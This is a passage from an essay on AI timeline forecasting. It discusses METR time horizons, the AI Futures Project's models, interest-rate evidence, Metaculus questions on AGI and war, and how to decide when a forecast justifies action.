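Some of this came from new data. METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the forecasters had thought, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. That second change rests on a judgement about one system, and it removes more than one and a half doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the new pace.

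By the project's next update, in the middle of 2026, the AI Futures Project was using three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method is easy to follow. If u is the current uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the time in which u − 1 doubles, the remaining time is

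T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which gives 21 months. If the current uplift is 1.2 instead, the answer is 33 months. That uplift is near the top of the range METR measured in an experiment, though METR thought the experiment's figures were too low. The fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey, combined with a doubling time of 3.5 months, gives nine months.

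All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because the same few people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

After METR's report, all of the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. For example, if a forecaster gives such AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027, the overall chance is 42%.

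The measurements behind these forecasts are also in doubt, because AI's time horizon varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected work inside AI companies than on METR's. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. Anyone using them to predict a date therefore has to decide which kind of task matters.

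Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the charts or *AI 2027* predicted. Evidence from real tasks is useful because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. However, Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both could be right about the companies they examined.

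### Interest rates

Interest rates are an appealing alternative because they reflect the decisions of people who mostly don't follow AI forecasts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. When the argument first appeared, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

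The version about growth follows from a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the interest rate would be 31%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops the argument formally for both rapid growth and extinction.

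These examples assume that people are certain about AI, and the effect is much smaller if they are not. Suppose there is a probability P that a bond's payment in 30 years will be nearly worthless to its owner, because AI has made everyone rich or killed them. The bond is then worth 1 − P times as much today, and its yearly yield rises by

x = −ln(1 − P) / 30

| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real interest rate |
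|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is almost certain, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance. Government borrowing or changes in saving could easily raise or lower rates by 0.7 percentage points.

The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth can affect saving differently. For example, if AI leads to new medicines that add decades to people's lives, money may be more useful to them after transformative AI arrives than before, which is a reason to save. People may also save in order to own part of an economy in which AI does most of the work. Few people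 would spend everything because of a 20% risk of extinction, since they would need the money in the other 80% of cases.

Investors could also be wrong about AI, as most forecasters have been. A rise in real rates would be more convincing if it coincided with news about AI and had no other obvious explanation, such as higher government deficits.

### Looking for more informative questions

Popular forecasting questions are often interesting in themselves, but we learn little about anything else from them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find more informative ones for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely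 each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of that chance.

An event is informative if it would change a forecaster's mind and is reasonably likely. One measure of this is the expected squared change in the forecaster's probability, p, which equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. A warning sign with a 30% chance of appearing would raise this to 45%, and its absence would lower it to about 9%. The expected squared change is 0.027, or 17% of the maximum of 0.16, which a perfect signal would give. A sign that would raise the probability to 90% but has only a 1% chance of appearing gives 3% of that maximum.

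McCaslin and colleagues also scored each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible. The best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. Another, on whether AI systems would deprive many people of money, movement or votes by 2030, scored 3.6%. The best of the ten popular platform questions scored only 0.28%, and one on whether AI would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

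The results rest on eight people who gave quick answers to unusually hard questions, so the factor of nine is very uncertain. The questions are also about extinction, and evidence that helps predict extinction may not help predict when transformative AI will arrive. For example, if AI matched human intelligence, these superforecasters would barely change their estimate of extinction risk, but it would be decisive evidence about AGI. To use the method as an early warning of transformative AI, researchers would need to repeat the interviews with a different final question, whether transformative AI will arrive by a certain date. The first real test will come in 2030, when researchers can see whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

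### Forecasts that link AI and war

A series of Metaculus questions about the five years after AGI combines the two kinds of forecast. In a November 2025 copy of *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), forecasters gave that event a 6% chance and a world war in the same five years an 8% chance. Each question had about 60 forecasters.

The 22% forecast for a world war before 2050 implies a risk of about 5% in an ordinary five-year period. The forecast for after AGI is 8%, so forecasters seem to think the risk will be somewhat higher then. But this doesn't show that they expect AGI to cause a war. Rivalry between the United States and China could lead to both a race for AGI and a war, so AGI and war would tend to occur together even if AGI didn't affect the risk. The difference is also small enough that it could come from different people answering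 the two questions.

A war could also change when AGI arrives. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" for a question, and in October 2025 the most popular one for weakly general AI was a Chinese war over Taiwan. Users marked it as making AI arrive earlier, which is surprising because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The list is not a serious forecast, though, since the next most popular factor was a joke about AI attending art school in Vienna.

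The aggregates don't suggest that a world war is near. The forecast has fallen since December 2024, even though the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in the meantime. The remaining risk could still justify a great deal of preparation, but the aggregates don't indicate that the next few years are much more dangerous than the years after them.

Other forecasts leave it unclear whether "general AI" would be transformative. The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, though only 35 people have answered. This is more than twice the usual rate but far below the tenfold acceleration that many forecasters use to define transformative AI. The employment forecast implies a larger change, with 39.7% of Americans in the relevant population still in work.

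Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to their September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before their November 2030 median for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, the platform's other forecasts don't fit the November 2030 date well, which is a reason not to treat it as a precise warning.

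### Acting on a forecast

Whether a forecast is good enough to act on depends on the cost of acting and the loss it would prevent. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the event's probability is above C/L. A government that can spend $1 billion to avoid a $20 billion loss should do so at any probability above 5%. It doesn't need to know whether the probability is 20% or 50%, and it can ignore changes in the aggregate that don't cross 5%.

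A patient philanthropist has a harder decision. Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year, and a donor can either spend it now or wait ten years. If AGI arrives first, the donor has lost the chance to influence it, and we can treat the money as worthless. Otherwise the fund will be 1.63 times as large. Waiting is better if

(1 − P) × 1.63 > 1

or when P, the chance of AGI within ten years, is below 39%. The latest Metaculus forecast gives general AI a 75% chance by October 2036, so the donor should spend. LEAP's experts give only about a 20% chance that their panel will have recognised AGI by 2039, so the donor should wait. The two forecasts use different definitions, and the donor first has to decide which event would really end the opportunity. Spending part of the money now is a reasonable response to that uncertainty.

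Nearly every group of forecasters has shortened its timelines, and that is the case for acting at all. Sarma and colleagues rate this shift as a robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. The forecasts also all changed in response to the same new AI systems, so their agreement mostly shows that those systems surprised people.

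Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to feel they had to meet that rate. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could attract the investment that makes it come true. It could also persuade governments to slow AI down, and the forecast would then look wrong even if AGI would have arrived by 2030 without their intervention.

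False alarms are likely even with a good signal. Suppose an alarm goes off 80% of the time when AGI is less than five years away and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the chance of AGI within five years is 10%, an alarm raises it to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

More than two-thirds of such alarms would be false. Even so, such an alarm could justify building the capacity to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, but not measures that make sense only if AGI is almost certain.

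Repeated false alarms also make forecasters less credible. When Kokotajlo's date moved back in November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that the United States had built its policy around a fantasy. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry too. But moving the median later did not rule out 2027, and a year after the revision Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. He may be wrong, but anyone who stopped preparing because of the first revision would have lost a year, which could do more harm than a false alarm if AI does arrive soon.

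Sarma and colleagues want governments to watch for observable developments instead of reacting to every new predicted date. They suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. In its November report, METR estimated how much faster research is going, which is relevant to the second development but doesn't measure how much of the research AI does. Only the companies have the data to measure that share directly, and the redactions show how hard it may be for outsiders to check.

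Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to set off policies automatically. AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none led to a big change in policy. People also tend to argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. So they would use different evidence for different decisions. Security measures should take effect as soon as a system demonstrates dangerous abilities, before companies release it. Help for workers can depend on actual job losses, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance because passing laws and building training capacity take years.
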